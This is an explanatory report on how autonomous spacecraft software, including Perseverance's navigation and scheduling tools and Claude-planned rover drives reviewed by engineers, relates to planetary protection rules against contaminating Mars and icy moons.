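In March 2024, Perseverance reached ground so rough that AutoNav could not find a path that its settings allowed. For two months, people planned each drive only as far as they could see in the rover's pictures. The average drive fell to 43 metres, compared with about 130 metres for drives under AutoNav.

The team then reviewed the limits and raised the maximum tilt AutoNav could plan for from 16 to 20 degrees, and later to 24 degrees after running thousands of simulated drives. The separate fault-protection limit stayed at 25 degrees. People therefore still decide how much risk the software may take, but they do so for a whole stretch of terrain rather than for each slope.

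The rover's estimate of its position also becomes less accurate as it drives, because it has no satellite navigation and small errors build up. To allow for these errors, the software shrinks the safe zones on its map and enlarges the forbidden ones. On a long enough drive, no permitted path is left and the rover stops. JPL developed Global Localization to address this. The rover matches a panorama of its surroundings to an orbital map, which typically reduces the uncertainty to a metre or two.

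AutoNav's most basic limitation is that it judges only the shape of the ground, so it can't distinguish loose sand from equally flat bedrock. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out. In the late summer of 2024, four out of five Perseverance drives on a steep, sandy slope ended early because the wheels slipped too much.

Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, trained a model to predict slipping from how the ground looks, using 43,000 images from 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving. Given one good patch of ground and one bad one, it would rank them correctly about 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for the best existing method in their comparison. They fed its predictions into AutoNav's planner on a test rover on Earth, but had to run the model on a separate computer because the rover's own was not powerful enough.

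Another experimental system takes its instructions in words. In *OWLS* (2026), Ku, Tevere and colleagues gave a description of ground that a rover can cross to a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text. The model scored every pixel of a camera image against the description, and a planner used the scores to choose a route and a speed. The team tested the system on a real rover on Earth and in simulations of Mars and the Moon.

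### Choosing targets and arranging the day

When a rover finishes a drive, it may be surrounded by rocks that nobody on Earth has seen. A program called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) can start studying them immediately. It finds rocks in a wide-angle picture and compares features such as size and brightness with what scientists have asked for. It then points a camera, or an instrument that fires a laser from a distance, at the best match. Every NASA Mars rover since Opportunity has used a system that picks out spots to photograph in detail. If it picks a dull rock, the scientists lose a few minutes of observing time. People still choose where to drill, which is a much bigger commitment.

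Software can also decide when a spacecraft acts. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 probe for short periods. Controllers gave it goals instead of a timed list of commands. It drew up its own plan, carried it out and diagnosed simulated faults. On the second day a rare timing error made the program hang, and controllers stopped the experiment. Three days later they ran a shorter version that met the remaining objectives.

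Perseverance has used Onboard Planner, a program with a narrower job, since 5 October 2023, as Chien, Francis and Gaines report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026). Before then, the team on Earth fixed the time of each activity. Nobody could predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so the team added generous margins, and the rover often sat idle or kept its heaters on longer than necessary.

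Now the team sends a list of activities and limits on when each may happen. The planner schedules them, along with the sleep periods that save the rover's battery and the heating that its motors and instruments need. It revises the schedule when an activity fails, finishes early or runs late. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports 10,688 rounds of scheduling in 656 Martian days, or about 16 a day.

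The developers kept the planner simple to save computing time. Once it has scheduled an activity, it does not try a different arrangement in the same round, so it may miss a better schedule. The developers also proved that the calculation always finishes. More than 150 staff took a training course before the planner went into service.

The team can mark some activities as optional, which the rover does only if it has spare energy and time. Over more than 300 Martian days, according to an informal analysis, the rover completed 96 per cent of these activities, which added about 7.7 per cent to its other work. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) puts the overall gain in scientific productivity at more than 10 per cent.

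Perseverance's Onboard Planner software was running in July 2024 when the rover sampled Cheyava Falls, a rock that may preserve traces of ancient microbes. The software could adjust the timing, but scientists had picked the rock.

### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints chosen by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude planned the routes on Earth.

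JPL's engineers first gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude then studied high-resolution images from the HiRISE camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a route, and criticised and revised its own draft. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which NASA developed for its earlier Mars rovers.

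The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that tracks more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. The rover's own cameras showed the sand ripples on both sides of one narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, and the engineers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

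JPL and Anthropic differ slightly on what information Claude had. JPL states that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic states that it had not seen the ground-level images that led the engineers to change the route. Anthropic's account is more specific, and it explains why the human review found something to correct.

Semafor's *NASA trials AI-powered driving of Mars rover* (2026) reported that NASA had allowed AI to "control" the Perseverance rover for two days. This is misleading, because Claude only proposed waypoints. The rover's main processor runs at 133 megahertz, far too slow for a model like Claude. During the drives, the rover's own software evaluated possible paths and steered between the waypoints, as it does when people set them.

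The engineers estimate that using Claude this way could halve the time they spend planning routes. Two successful drives are encouraging but provide little evidence of how often such a model would make a serious mistake. Neither organisation's account compares Claude's route with one a human planner drew independently over the same ground.

In August 2026, NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing Perseverance's routes, according to Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* ("The Perseverance rover now drives almost alone on Mars", 2026). As of 5 December 2026, there seems to be no report of another drive planned by Claude.

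### Missions far from Earth

NASA's Dragonfly, due to launch in 2028, will have to fly between sites on Titan without help from Earth. A typical flight of the eight-rotor craft should last about half an hour, less than the signal delay, so Dragonfly will have landed before controllers learn that it took off.

Dragonfly's designers plan to keep people involved between flights. It can fly ahead to inspect a possible landing site, then turn back and land on ground it has already surveyed. Scientists can study the measurements before they send Dragonfly to the new site. In flight, onboard software will handle navigation and look for a safe spot to touch down. Aerospace America reported in October 2026 that Dragonfly was in integration and testing.

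A lander on Europa would have less time for such consultation. NASA has studied one but has not committed to building it. The lander would run on batteries and probably last only a few weeks. In 2022 a JPL team tested software for such a lander on the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska. The software weighed the likely scientific value of each action against the uncertainty of its outcome.

The same laboratory has tested EELS, a snake-like robot, on the Athabasca Glacier in Canada. Its developers hope that a later version could climb down the vents of Enceladus towards the ocean. Maps from orbit can't show the inside of a vent, so people would have much less information for setting waypoints and keep-out zones. Abcouwer and colleagues expect that some rovers on icy worlds may have to work for several Earth days without human input. Grande, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Planetary Exploration Horizon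 2061*, expect future missions to need highly autonomous vehicles that travel through liquids, as well as drills and onboard sample selection.

Such missions would also collect far more data than they could send back. According to Stahl, a single instrument on a Europa lander might gather 40 times as much data in one minute as the lander could transmit in its lifetime. Software on board would have to summarise the measurements and choose what to send. ESA's Rosalind Franklin rover will use AI in its search for organic compounds on Mars, and Dragonfly will carry similar technology.

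*Science Autonomy using Machine Learning for Astrobiology* (Da Poian, Theiling and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting instruments make more decisions. It focuses on mass spectrometers, which identify chemicals by the masses of their molecules. Onboard software would look for patterns in each result, then decide whether to store it, send it to Earth or take another measurement. It could also choose which sample to analyse next. For now, old, radiation-tolerant processors limit what such software can do. Curiosity uses a processor design from the 1990s, and newer chips need long testing before a mission can rely on them.

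Da Poian and colleagues insist that people will make the final judgement on any sign of life. But scientists can only judge the data they receive, and a program that looks for familiar chemistry might discard traces of an unfamiliar kind of life. The proposal partly addresses this with software that flags results that fit no known pattern, though someone must still decide in advance how unusual a result must be to be worth sending.

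### Who sets the goal, and who can stop the action?

None of these systems chooses its own mission. They differ in how much people specify beforehand and in whether anyone can object before the spacecraft acts.

| Case | Who sets the goal | What or who chooses the action | Who or what can veto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe mode | Engineers, through preset limits | Fault-protection software | Nobody in time; controllers can direct the recovery |
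| Perseverance's landing | People, who chose the crater and mapped its hazards | Landing software | Nobody on Earth in time |
| Drive under AutoNav | People, who set waypoints and zones | AutoNav, metre by metre | ACE and fault protection during the drive; people beforehand |
| Target selection by AEGIS | Scientists, who describe the rocks they want | AEGIS | People beforehand, by leaving it out of the day's plan |
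| Onboard Planner | People, who list the activities | The planner, which sets their timing | Preset limits and fault protection; people beforehand |
| Claude-planned drives | The mission team | Claude for the waypoints, the rover's software for the path between them | Engineers before transmission; onboard checks during the drive |
| Dragonfly flight (planned) | People, who pick the next site | Flight software | People before take-off; onboard checks in the air |
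| Europa lander (concept) | Scientists, who set priorities | Onboard software, which could choose samples and their order | Onboard limits; people only when there is time to consult them |

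## Which onboard decisions could cause contamination?

Nobody has documented a rover autonomously driving into a special region. However, onboard software has caused at least one lander to crash, and probably two. One orbiter was also lost before a manoeuvre that its planetary protection plan relied on, but in that case the spacecraft was carrying out a mistake made by people on Earth.

### Driving into a special region

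The strictest rules for Mars apply when a spacecraft reaches a special region by what COSPAR calls "horizontal or vertical mobility". Horizontal mobility means driving, and presumably hopping or flying, while vertical mobility means drilling, digging or melting. The clause makes no exception for accidents, and it applies whether a person or a program chose the route.

Sterilising only the parts that touch a special region suits a drill better than a wheel. Engineers can keep a drill bit in a sealed box, but a rover's wheels roll for months beneath a body that may shed microbes onto them. A rover meant to drive into a special region may therefore need to be sterile all over.

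NASA had to consider this problem for Curiosity, which launched in Category IVa and so may not enter a special region. In August 2011, three months before the launch, scientists studying orbital images described narrow dark streaks that grew down Martian slopes in warm seasons and faded in cold ones. Salty water was a plausible explanation, and planetary protection specialists treated the streaks as special regions until someone could show otherwise. Images from 2012 later revealed possible streaks on the mountain that NASA had sent Curiosity to climb.

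By 2016, the rover's planned route passed within a few kilometres of one of the streaks. Nobody proposed driving onto it, but NASA's planetary protection staff considered whether microbes could reach it from a distance and whether the rover should take another route, although there was only one obvious way up to the rocks the scientists most wanted to study.

People on Earth had plenty of time to decide whether to send Curiosity to the streak. Even at Perseverance's record pace of 411.7 metres in a day, a rover would need about five days to cover two kilometres. Onboard navigation software picks a path between waypoints, so it could not have taken Curiosity to the streak unless people had sent the rover most of the way.

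Later research made the streaks look much less dangerous. In 2015 a team had reported signs of water-bearing salts at several of them, but other researchers found that processing the orbital data could produce a similar signal where there were none. In 2017 Colin Dundas of the US Geological Survey and his colleagues measured 151 streaks at ten sites. Nearly all were on slopes steeper than 27 degrees, and they stopped at the angle where dry sand stops sliding. Flowing water should have continued onto gentler ground. In 2025 Valentin Bickel and Adomas Valantinas used machine learning to map about half a million dark streaks across Mars and concluded that dust and wind explained them better than water.

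Dry sand doesn't fully explain why some streaks return each year, so a little water may still play a part. But during one rover's lifetime, scientists went from seeing the hillside as unremarkable to thinking it might be habitable, then largely dropped that idea. A rover that relied on a map stored at launch would have ignored the streaks, and if its map had last been updated in 2015, it would still be avoiding them.

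Unmapped ice or brine is harder to guard against, and a spacecraft can expose material below the surface without anyone deciding to dig. Spirit's right front wheel jammed in 2006, and the rover dragged it for the rest of the mission. In 2007 the wheel scraped a shallow trench that exposed nearly pure silica, a possible sign of ancient hot springs. When Phoenix landed in 2008, its engines blew away loose soil and exposed ice under the lander. Neither event broke the rules, because Phoenix had been prepared for contact with ice and Spirit found no liquid water.

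Robots may get more of this work in future, because COSPAR wants them to examine any uncharacterised Martian site before astronauts go there.

### Drilling and melting

People still decide where a Mars rover drills, and they usually have days to do so. They can stop a drill partway down, but pulling it out doesn't remove the microbes it has left behind. A sterile tool can also pick up new microbes after landing, for instance by brushing against the rover's body. NASA could reclassify Curiosity after engineers opened its box of sterile drill bits on Earth, but on Mars the team would have to notice the contact in pictures or arm data before drilling the next hole. Software that chose the next hole by itself would need some record of what the tool had touched.

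For icy worlds, COSPAR requires teams to include this kind of recontamination in the calculation for any part that will touch ground warmer than -28°C.

A spacecraft can also create a habitable place where none existed. Curiosity and Perseverance each carry a generator that started out producing about 2,000 watts of heat from decaying plutonium. On the surface, that heat escapes into the air. If a crash buried the generator deep in solid ice, the ice would carry the heat away much more slowly, and some of it would melt. Once the flow of heat settled down, the radius of the melted ball would be roughly:

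r = Q ÷ (4π × k × ΔT)

The radius of the melted pocket is Q ÷ (4πkΔT), where Q is the generator's heat in watts, k is the ice's thermal conductivity (about 2.4 watts per metre per degree), and ΔT is how many degrees the surrounding ice is below its melting point. For ice at -60°C, the radius is 2,000 ÷ (4π × 2.4 × 60), or about 1.1 metres, and the ice would be warmer than -28°C out to about two metres. Plutonium-238 takes 88 years to lose half its heat, so the pocket's radius would still be about 75 centimetres after 50 years, when the period of biological exploration for that mission ended. Ice at -170°C conducts heat better and needs more warming to melt, which reduces the initial radius to about 30 centimetres.

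This simplified calculation assumes clean ice and an intact generator. Real Martian ground is a mixture of ice and soil, and near the surface some of the water would escape as vapour. No such generator has crashed into Martian ice, but a crash like this would supply both the warmth and the microbes, so an analyst can't treat the two as independent.

The rules are vague about such a pocket. COSPAR wants spacecraft-induced special regions on Mars evaluated case by case. On icy worlds, the Policy's allowance for heat from a landing or crash covers only "transient" heat, but the Policy doesn't define how long that can last. Heat from a generator that stays warm for decades doesn't seem to qualify.

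Melt probes would do the same thing on purpose. A melt probe uses a heated nose to melt its way down through ice, and the water refreezes above it. In 2014 researchers collected brine from inside an Antarctic glacier with a melt probe called IceMole, which they had cleaned to protect the microbes there. No melt probe has flown in space. On Europa, if a probe could reach warm ice, the limit of 1 in 10,000 would apply to the whole lander, including any part that stayed on the surface.

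Distance from Earth alone would not force such a probe to make its own decisions. If the ice were 20 kilometres thick and warmed steadily from -170°C at the top to 0°C at the bottom, the probe would pass -28°C at a depth of about 17 kilometres. At one metre an hour, it would take almost two years to get there and would sink less than two metres while waiting for a reply from Earth.

A probe melting through Europa's ice might still have to decide alone if it lost its link to the surface, or if it could not stop for long without freezing in place. It might also reach warm ice much earlier than expected, since Europa may have pockets of water near the surface. Once the probe had melted into a pocket, it could not climb back out, and the water would already have touched its hull.

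### Landing and crashing

A lander has the least time for its decisions, and some have gone wrong. On 19 October 2016, Europe's Schiaparelli lander was descending by parachute when its rotation sensor reached the top of its range for about a second. The software combined that reading with others and calculated that the lander was below ground. With the lander still about 3.7 kilometres up, the software released the parachute, fired the engines for about three seconds and switched on the equipment meant for use after landing.

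NASA probably lost Mars Polar Lander in a similar way on 3 December 1999. Investigators concluded that a jolt from the unfolding legs most likely produced a false touchdown signal, and that the software then shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. They could not confirm this because the lander sent no data during the descent. The lander was supposed to touch down near the south pole and dig for ice with its arm, according to JPL's press kit for the arrival of its sister mission, Mars Climate Orbiter.

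Neither mistake necessarily broke the contamination rules. NASA's Office of Planetary Protection lists both landers in Category IVa. The present limit for that category counts microbes buried in the spacecraft as well as exposed ones, and a crash can release all of them. A team that meets this limit has therefore allowed for the worst contamination a landing program could cause on ordinary ground, but not for an error that brings the lander down in a special region, where the limit is 30 surface spores.

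### Losing an orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999. According to JPL, controllers had sent the commands for the engine burn that would put it into orbit three days earlier. The burn was to last about 16 minutes, and the spacecraft would pass behind Mars five minutes into it. A radio signal took 11 minutes each way, so even an instant reply to the first news of the burn would have arrived after the engine had stopped. JPL's *NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter Believed to be Lost* (1999) reported that day that all the information before the burn had looked normal.

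Software on the ground had supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds to a program that used newton-seconds, so navigators underestimated the effect of many small thruster firings. The onboard software followed the commands people had given it, and the orbiter passed about 57 kilometres above Mars instead of the planned 226. It probably broke up in the atmosphere.

The protection plan depended on a manoeuvre that the orbiter could no longer perform. After about two years of mapping, the orbiter was to serve as a radio relay for up to two more, climbing to a higher orbit during that phase. JPL explains that this would satisfy the planetary protection rules by delaying the eventual crash, which was a reasonable plan for a working spacecraft. The rules also required a low probability of impact after failures, but one loss can't show that the estimated probability was wrong.

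*When Biospheres Collide* (2015), NASA's history of planetary protection, gives better grounds for doubting the estimate. It describes an independent review of the 1999 losses that found too little money, too little testing and a "willingness to cut corners". The head of the review said that missions needed enough margin to survive human error. An estimate of impact risk that includes hardware failures but omits mistakes made by engineers under pressure will be too low. The book counts the losses as possible contamination of Mars. NASA estimated how many spores the failed missions had released there, according to *MGS, MCO, MPL, and Mars Odyssey* (2004), an abstract for a report to COSPAR.

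Mars Global Surveyor last communicated with Earth on 2 November 2006. NASA's investigators traced the loss to a bad set of commands from five months before. The orbiter turned to a position where sunlight overheated a battery, because its programmed safety response did not check whether the position was thermally safe. *Planetary protection status of NASA space missions* (Barengoltz, 2006) had reported earlier that year that the orbiter had met its protection requirements through the long life of its orbit. It stayed in that orbit, so the failure did not undo its protection.

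MAVEN's systems looked normal before it passed behind Mars on 6 December 2025, but NASA's antennas picked up no signal afterwards. NASA declared the spacecraft unrecoverable on 3 June 2026. Engineers had found a fragment of data in recorded radio signals showing that, when MAVEN emerged, it was in safe mode and spinning unusually fast, and that something had disturbed its orbit. The spin then drained its batteries. NASA had not yet established the root cause and expected a final report later in the year, so it is unclear whether an onboard decision contributed.

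MAVEN's protection plan had assumed a crash from the start. NASA's 2013 press kit explains that the spacecraft would fall to Mars after its fuel ran out. According to the *FAQs* from LASP, the University of Colorado laboratory that led MAVEN's science, engineers modelled how the spacecraft would break up, how hot each component would get, and how many organisms the heat would kill. They calculated that fewer than 500,000 spores would reach Mars.

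The loss of control therefore changed when and where MAVEN will fall, but not the basis of its compliance. The spacecraft should stay in orbit for another 50 to 100 years, according to *NASA declares its Mars Maven spacecraft dead after 6 months of silence* (Dunn, 2026). It would then crash in 2076 or later, after the 50-year period that began with its 2013 launch. This is only an estimate, and nobody can track the spacecraft. The Planetary Society's *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?* calls MAVEN the first spacecraft that NASA has accidentally, physically lost in orbit around another planet.

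Decades of ultraviolet light should also kill microbes on the outside of MAVEN, although Schuerger and colleagues found that dust and clumps of spores slow the process. The light can't reach microbes inside the spacecraft, so the team has to rely on the original cleaning and the heat of entry for those.

### Disposing of a spacecraft on purpose

NASA had little reason to sterilise Galileo when it launched the spacecraft to Jupiter in 1989. An archived page from NASA's Planetary Protection Office lists both Galileo and Cassini, the later Saturn orbiter, in Category II. Their teams only had to document their plans and were expected to keep accidental impacts unlikely. Galileo later found strong evidence of an ocean inside Europa, and Cassini found jets of water escaping from Enceladus. An accident with either spacecraft could now do far more harm than people had assumed at launch.

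NASA destroyed the Galileo spacecraft by sending it into Jupiter on 21 September 2003, and Cassini by sending it into Saturn on 15 September 2017. Both were running low on the fuel that controllers needed to steer them away from the planets' moons.

Cassini's team planned its disposal so that the spacecraft didn't have to keep working until the last day. On 22 April 2017, Titan's gravity bent Cassini's path into a series of dives between Saturn and its rings. A failure before that flyby would have left the spacecraft uncontrolled among the moons. After the flyby, Cassini would have entered Saturn's atmosphere in September even if it had never fired its thrusters again, so if it had failed in May or June, scientists would have lost measurements but Enceladus would have been safe.

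Three later missions to Jupiter rely on different endings:

- **Juno** needs no final burn. NASA expects its orbit to decay until Jupiter pulls it in, and its planned operations no longer carry any possibility of hitting Europa.
- **JUICE** is to end its mission in orbit around Ganymede in the 2030s and then crash there. If it fails in that orbit, it will also crash on Ganymede, only sooner. A failure during its two earlier flybys of Europa would matter more.
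- **Europa Clipper**, due at Jupiter in 2030, is to fly past Europa about 50 times. Planners favour a final crash on Ganymede. If the spacecraft fails during the flybys, it will still be on a path that crosses Europa's orbit.

The plans for JUICE and Europa Clipper allow a crash on Ganymede because debris there would take thousands of years to reach warm ice. Europa has no such delay to protect it, and a dead spacecraft left circling Jupiter might hit it centuries later as the moons' gravity altered its path. NASA's Office of Planetary Protection lists Europa Clipper in Category III. The team for such a mission must promise to crash the spacecraft somewhere else and also estimate how likely it is to fail on the way, how many microbes it carries, and how many of them radiation will have killed by the time it hits anything.

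Juno's history shows how easily a planned burn can be cancelled. In October 2016, two valves in its engine system opened too slowly during a check, and the team postponed a major burn that it later cancelled. Within days, the spacecraft put itself into safe mode about 13 hours before a close pass of Jupiter. Neither problem endangered a moon, but a safe mode at the wrong time could cancel a disposal burn, and the spacecraft might not get another chance.

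At present, people decide when a mission ends, usually months or years ahead. They have an incentive to wait because each extra orbit brings more data and the spacecraft might not fail before disposal. A program that managed fuel to maximize scientific return would also tend to postpone disposal unless its designers reserved enough fuel for it.

### Deciding not to bring a sample home

Under COSPAR's Policy, a team should abandon a restricted sample, such as one from Mars, and keep the spacecraft from returning to Earth or the Moon if the team thinks the containment has failed and can't sterilise the sample. The same applies if new evidence changes a sample's class from unrestricted to restricted during the mission and the team can't assure its safe return.

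No robotic mission has yet tested the rule. NASA's Office of Planetary Protection lists only three completed restricted returns, the crewed Moon missions Apollo 11, 12 and 14. The robotic missions that have returned samples from asteroids, a comet and the solar wind were all unrestricted, but two had the kinds of failure the rule is meant to deal with.

On 20 October 2020 NASA's OSIRIS-REx collected material from the asteroid Bennu. Two days later, people on Earth saw in its pictures that pebbles had wedged a flap open and bits of the sample were drifting away. They had the spacecraft seal the collector in its capsule about a week after the sampling. The leak was easy to see because it was large and in front of a camera. Sensors can check that a lid has closed, but they would probably miss a grain of Martian dust stuck to the outside of a container. That grain would matter because the Policy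 requires the team to sterilise or contain everything that has touched unsterilised material.

The other failure occurred when NASA's Genesis capsule returned to Earth in September 2004. Its parachutes didn't open because engineers had installed their trigger switches the wrong way round. By then nobody could have turned the capsule back, and it hit the Utah desert at about 310 kilometres an hour and broke open. COSPAR absolutely prohibits a destructive impact when a capsule is carrying restricted samples.

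The last chance to refuse a return comes when the spacecraft releases its capsule. OSIRIS-REx did this about four hours before landing, from roughly 100,000 kilometres away. Its controllers had kept it on a course that would miss Earth until a small manoeuvre two weeks before the release. If they had decided not to release the capsule, the spacecraft would have flown past Earth and could have tried again in 2025. A signal takes a third of a second to travel that distance, so the spacecraft did not need to make the decision itself.

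Earlier rules set fixed points at which people decided whether a mission could proceed. *When Biospheres Collide* reproduces, in its appendices, the requirements for restricted samples from Europa and small bodies. A mission needed approval before launch, before leaving the other world and before committing to enter Earth's atmosphere. The team also needed a way to verify the container's seal before the return. The 2026 Policy keeps the rule on abandoning a sample, but its guidelines for return missions include neither the three approvals nor the seal check. They also don't specify how strongly a team must suspect a leak before abandoning a sample that may have cost billions of dollars.

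Signal delay means a spacecraft must make its own decisions mainly during landings and large engine burns. People have days or longer to make most other decisions, unless the spacecraft loses contact or is running out of power.

| Decision | Time available | Can it be undone? | Who or what decides today | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which ground to drive over | Days for a mapped region; moments for the next metre | Not once microbes reach a habitable place | People set waypoints and zones; software picks the path | No known contamination of a special region |
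| Where to drill | Usually days | No | People | Accidental exposure of buried material documented; contamination of brine hypothetical |
| Whether a melt probe should go deeper | Hours or days, if it keeps its radio link | No | Nobody yet | Hypothetical in space |
| When to drop a parachute or stop the engines | Seconds | No | Landing software | Schiaparelli documented; Mars Polar Lander probable |
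| How to enter orbit | Days to prepare; minutes once the burn begins | No | People write the commands; the spacecraft carries them out | Mars Climate Orbiter lost through an error on Earth |
| How to respond to a fault in orbit | Seconds to hours | Sometimes, if contact returns | Fault-protection software, then people | Mars Global Surveyor documented; cause of MAVEN's loss unknown |
| When to dispose of a spacecraft | Months or years | Only while fuel remains | People | Galileo and Cassini destroyed as planned; a moon hit by a dead spacecraft hypothetical |
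| Whether to bring a restricted sample home | Months, ending a few hours before entry | Until the capsule's release | People | Leak and crash documented with unrestricted samples only |

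## How can a contamination limit be built into an autonomous spacecraft?

Planetary protection limits are probabilities and spore counts, which a rover cannot measure while it drives. Engineers have to turn them into rules that hardware or software can enforce, such as a boundary on a map or a temperature at which a drill stops.

The invented rover from the probability chain shows what a limit would mean for driving software. It carries 300,000 microbes, and if it enters a special region, it has a 3 in 1,000 chance of contaminating Mars. To keep the mission within 1 in 10,000, engineers must hold the chance of entry to:

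(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (3 ÷ 1,000) = 1 ÷ 30

If that allowance is split equally among 1,000 rover drives, the chance of entry on each drive must be no more than about 1 in 30,000.

### Cleaning the whole spacecraft

A cleaner rover can drive less carefully because it is allowed a higher chance of entering a special region. With 30,000 microbes aboard, the allowed chance rises to 1 in 3. With 10,000, the rover would meet the contamination limit even if it were certain to enter a special region, so no navigation error could make it exceed the limit.

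Technicians finish cleaning the spacecraft before launch, so a software bug, a bad map or a lost signal can't undo their work. But COSPAR's limit of 30 spores for special regions applies only to surfaces, while spores inside glue and paint count only towards the total of 500,000. If landing software crashed the spacecraft into a special region, some of the spores inside these materials could escape. Heating the whole lander would kill most of them, but every part would have to survive the heat.

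Sterilising only the parts that will touch the special region is easier, but the protection then depends on software, because the program that moves the arm must keep a sterile drill from touching any unsterilised surface.

### Forbidden zones on the map

The keep-in and keep-out zones that keep Perseverance away from hazards could also keep it out of a special region. Their usefulness depends on how well the rover can locate itself.

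Perseverance's estimate of its position can be wrong by up to 35 metres on a long drive, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). Since 2 February 2026, the rover has been able to correct this error during regular operations using Global Localization, which takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. Planners can now draw tighter zones, and the rover can drive much further without contacting Earth.

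The same improvement removes an accidental safeguard. Previously, the rover had to stop when its position became too uncertain, and specialists on Earth studied its panorama to check its location before it went on, which could take a day or more. These stops also gave them a regular chance to notice unexpected ground.

Where a zone should end depends on how far wind might carry microbes, and locating a rover to within 25 centimetres doesn't help determine that distance. In JPL's *NASA Weighs Use of Rover to Image Potential Mars Water Sites*, Catharine Conley said that how close Curiosity could safely get to the dark streaks was "exactly the question" to address early.

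Keep-in zones, which confine a rover to approved ground, are safer than keep-out zones. A rover with only keep-out zones may drive into a special region that planners overlooked. With keep-in zones, it can enter that region only if the planners mistakenly approved the ground. Neither kind of zone helps if there is brine beneath an approved route. The same program chooses the route and enforces the zones, so one bug could make both functions fail.

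### Planning under a risk limit

A planner can also treat the zone's edge as a matter of probability. In chance-constrained planning, people set the highest acceptable probability of breaking a rule, and the software looks for the cheapest plan that stays below it. For a forbidden zone, the constraint is:

P(xₜ is in F for at least one step t from 1 to T) ≤ Δ

Here xₜ is the rover's position at step t, F is the forbidden zone, T is the number of steps and Δ is the permitted risk. For the invented rover, Δ is 1/30 for the mission or about 1/30,000 for one drive.

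*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) presents a planner of this kind and tests it in simulations of a small aircraft and a cargo spacecraft approaching another craft. In one scenario, passengers accept at most a 0.001 per cent risk of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The limit can't be zero, because a large enough gust could always push the aircraft off course.

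Many planners instead subtract points for entering a forbidden place. Ono and colleagues point out that even a very large penalty doesn't guarantee any particular limit on the probability of entry. A rover might accept a substantial risk of entering a special region if the rocks on the far side were worth enough points. A chance constraint rules out any plan that exceeds the risk limit, however many points the science is worth.

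The probability of entering the zone at least once is hard to calculate, but it can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for each step. A planner can therefore give each step a share of the allowed risk and keep the total below Δ. Equal shares are safe but wasteful, so Ono and colleagues let the software divide the risk unequally. If only 50 of the invented rover's 1,000 drives pass near a special region, each of those could have a 1 in 1,500 chance of entry and the others almost none. The software would have to track the total risk across the whole mission, because a rover that used the full 1 in 30 on every drive could expect to enter a special region about 33 times.

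The permitted risk also determines how far the rover must stay from a forbidden zone. Suppose the rover's position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and its route passes the zone's straight edge once. At a planned distance of 30 metres, or three standard deviations, the chance of crossing the edge is about 1 in 740. At 40 metres it is about 1 in 32,000, which meets the limit for one drive. Verma and colleagues report that Perseverance's team uses three standard deviations when it checks that a drill placement won't damage the rover. That margin would be too small for a forbidden zone if many drives passed close to the edge.

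These calculations depend on an accurate model of what can go wrong. Ono and colleagues assumed that errors follow a bell curve and that the model of the vehicle is known. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (2024) puts an upper limit on the chance of mission failure for a solar-powered Moon rover, but assumes that faults occur at a known, constant average rate. Nobody knows how often Mars maps omit special regions. If the invented rover's route had a 1 in 20 chance of crossing an unmapped special region, the mission would exceed its 1 in 30 limit even with perfect driving.

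### An independent monitor

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. It fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A separate safety system calculated that it was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the case to introduce a general design with three parts:

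- a main controller, which may be a person or a complicated program that nobody can fully verify;
- a monitor, which checks whether the controller's next command would be safe;
- a simple backup, which takes over if it would not.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, then change the main software without repeating that work. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) describes a version in which a filter alters an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller.

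The monitor has to act before the spacecraft breaks the rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A rover on a sandy slope above a special region could also be unable to stop in time, because it might keep sliding after its wheels stop.

Rovers already have monitors of this sort. In May 2015 Curiosity stopped partway through three of four drives because its wheels slipped more than its limit allowed, according to JPL's *NASA's Curiosity Rover Adjusts Route Up Martian Mountain*. The software compared how far the wheels had turned with how far the rover's pictures showed it had moved.

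But a slip monitor protects the rover, not Mars. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in driverless cars, where most monitors look for collisions or bad local manoeuvres but don't check whether a high-level command is compatible with a mission's other rules, such as avoiding restricted regions.

A contamination monitor would also need a quantity it can measure. On an icy world, the limit is a temperature of -28°C, so a thermometer could help if it measured the ice ahead before the probe warmed it. On Mars, the definition of a special region also includes water activity, which a rover can't easily measure in ground it hasn't touched.

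The backup action also has to be safe. A rover can usually stop, but a lander can't stop in mid-descent, and a melt probe that stops for too long may freeze in place.

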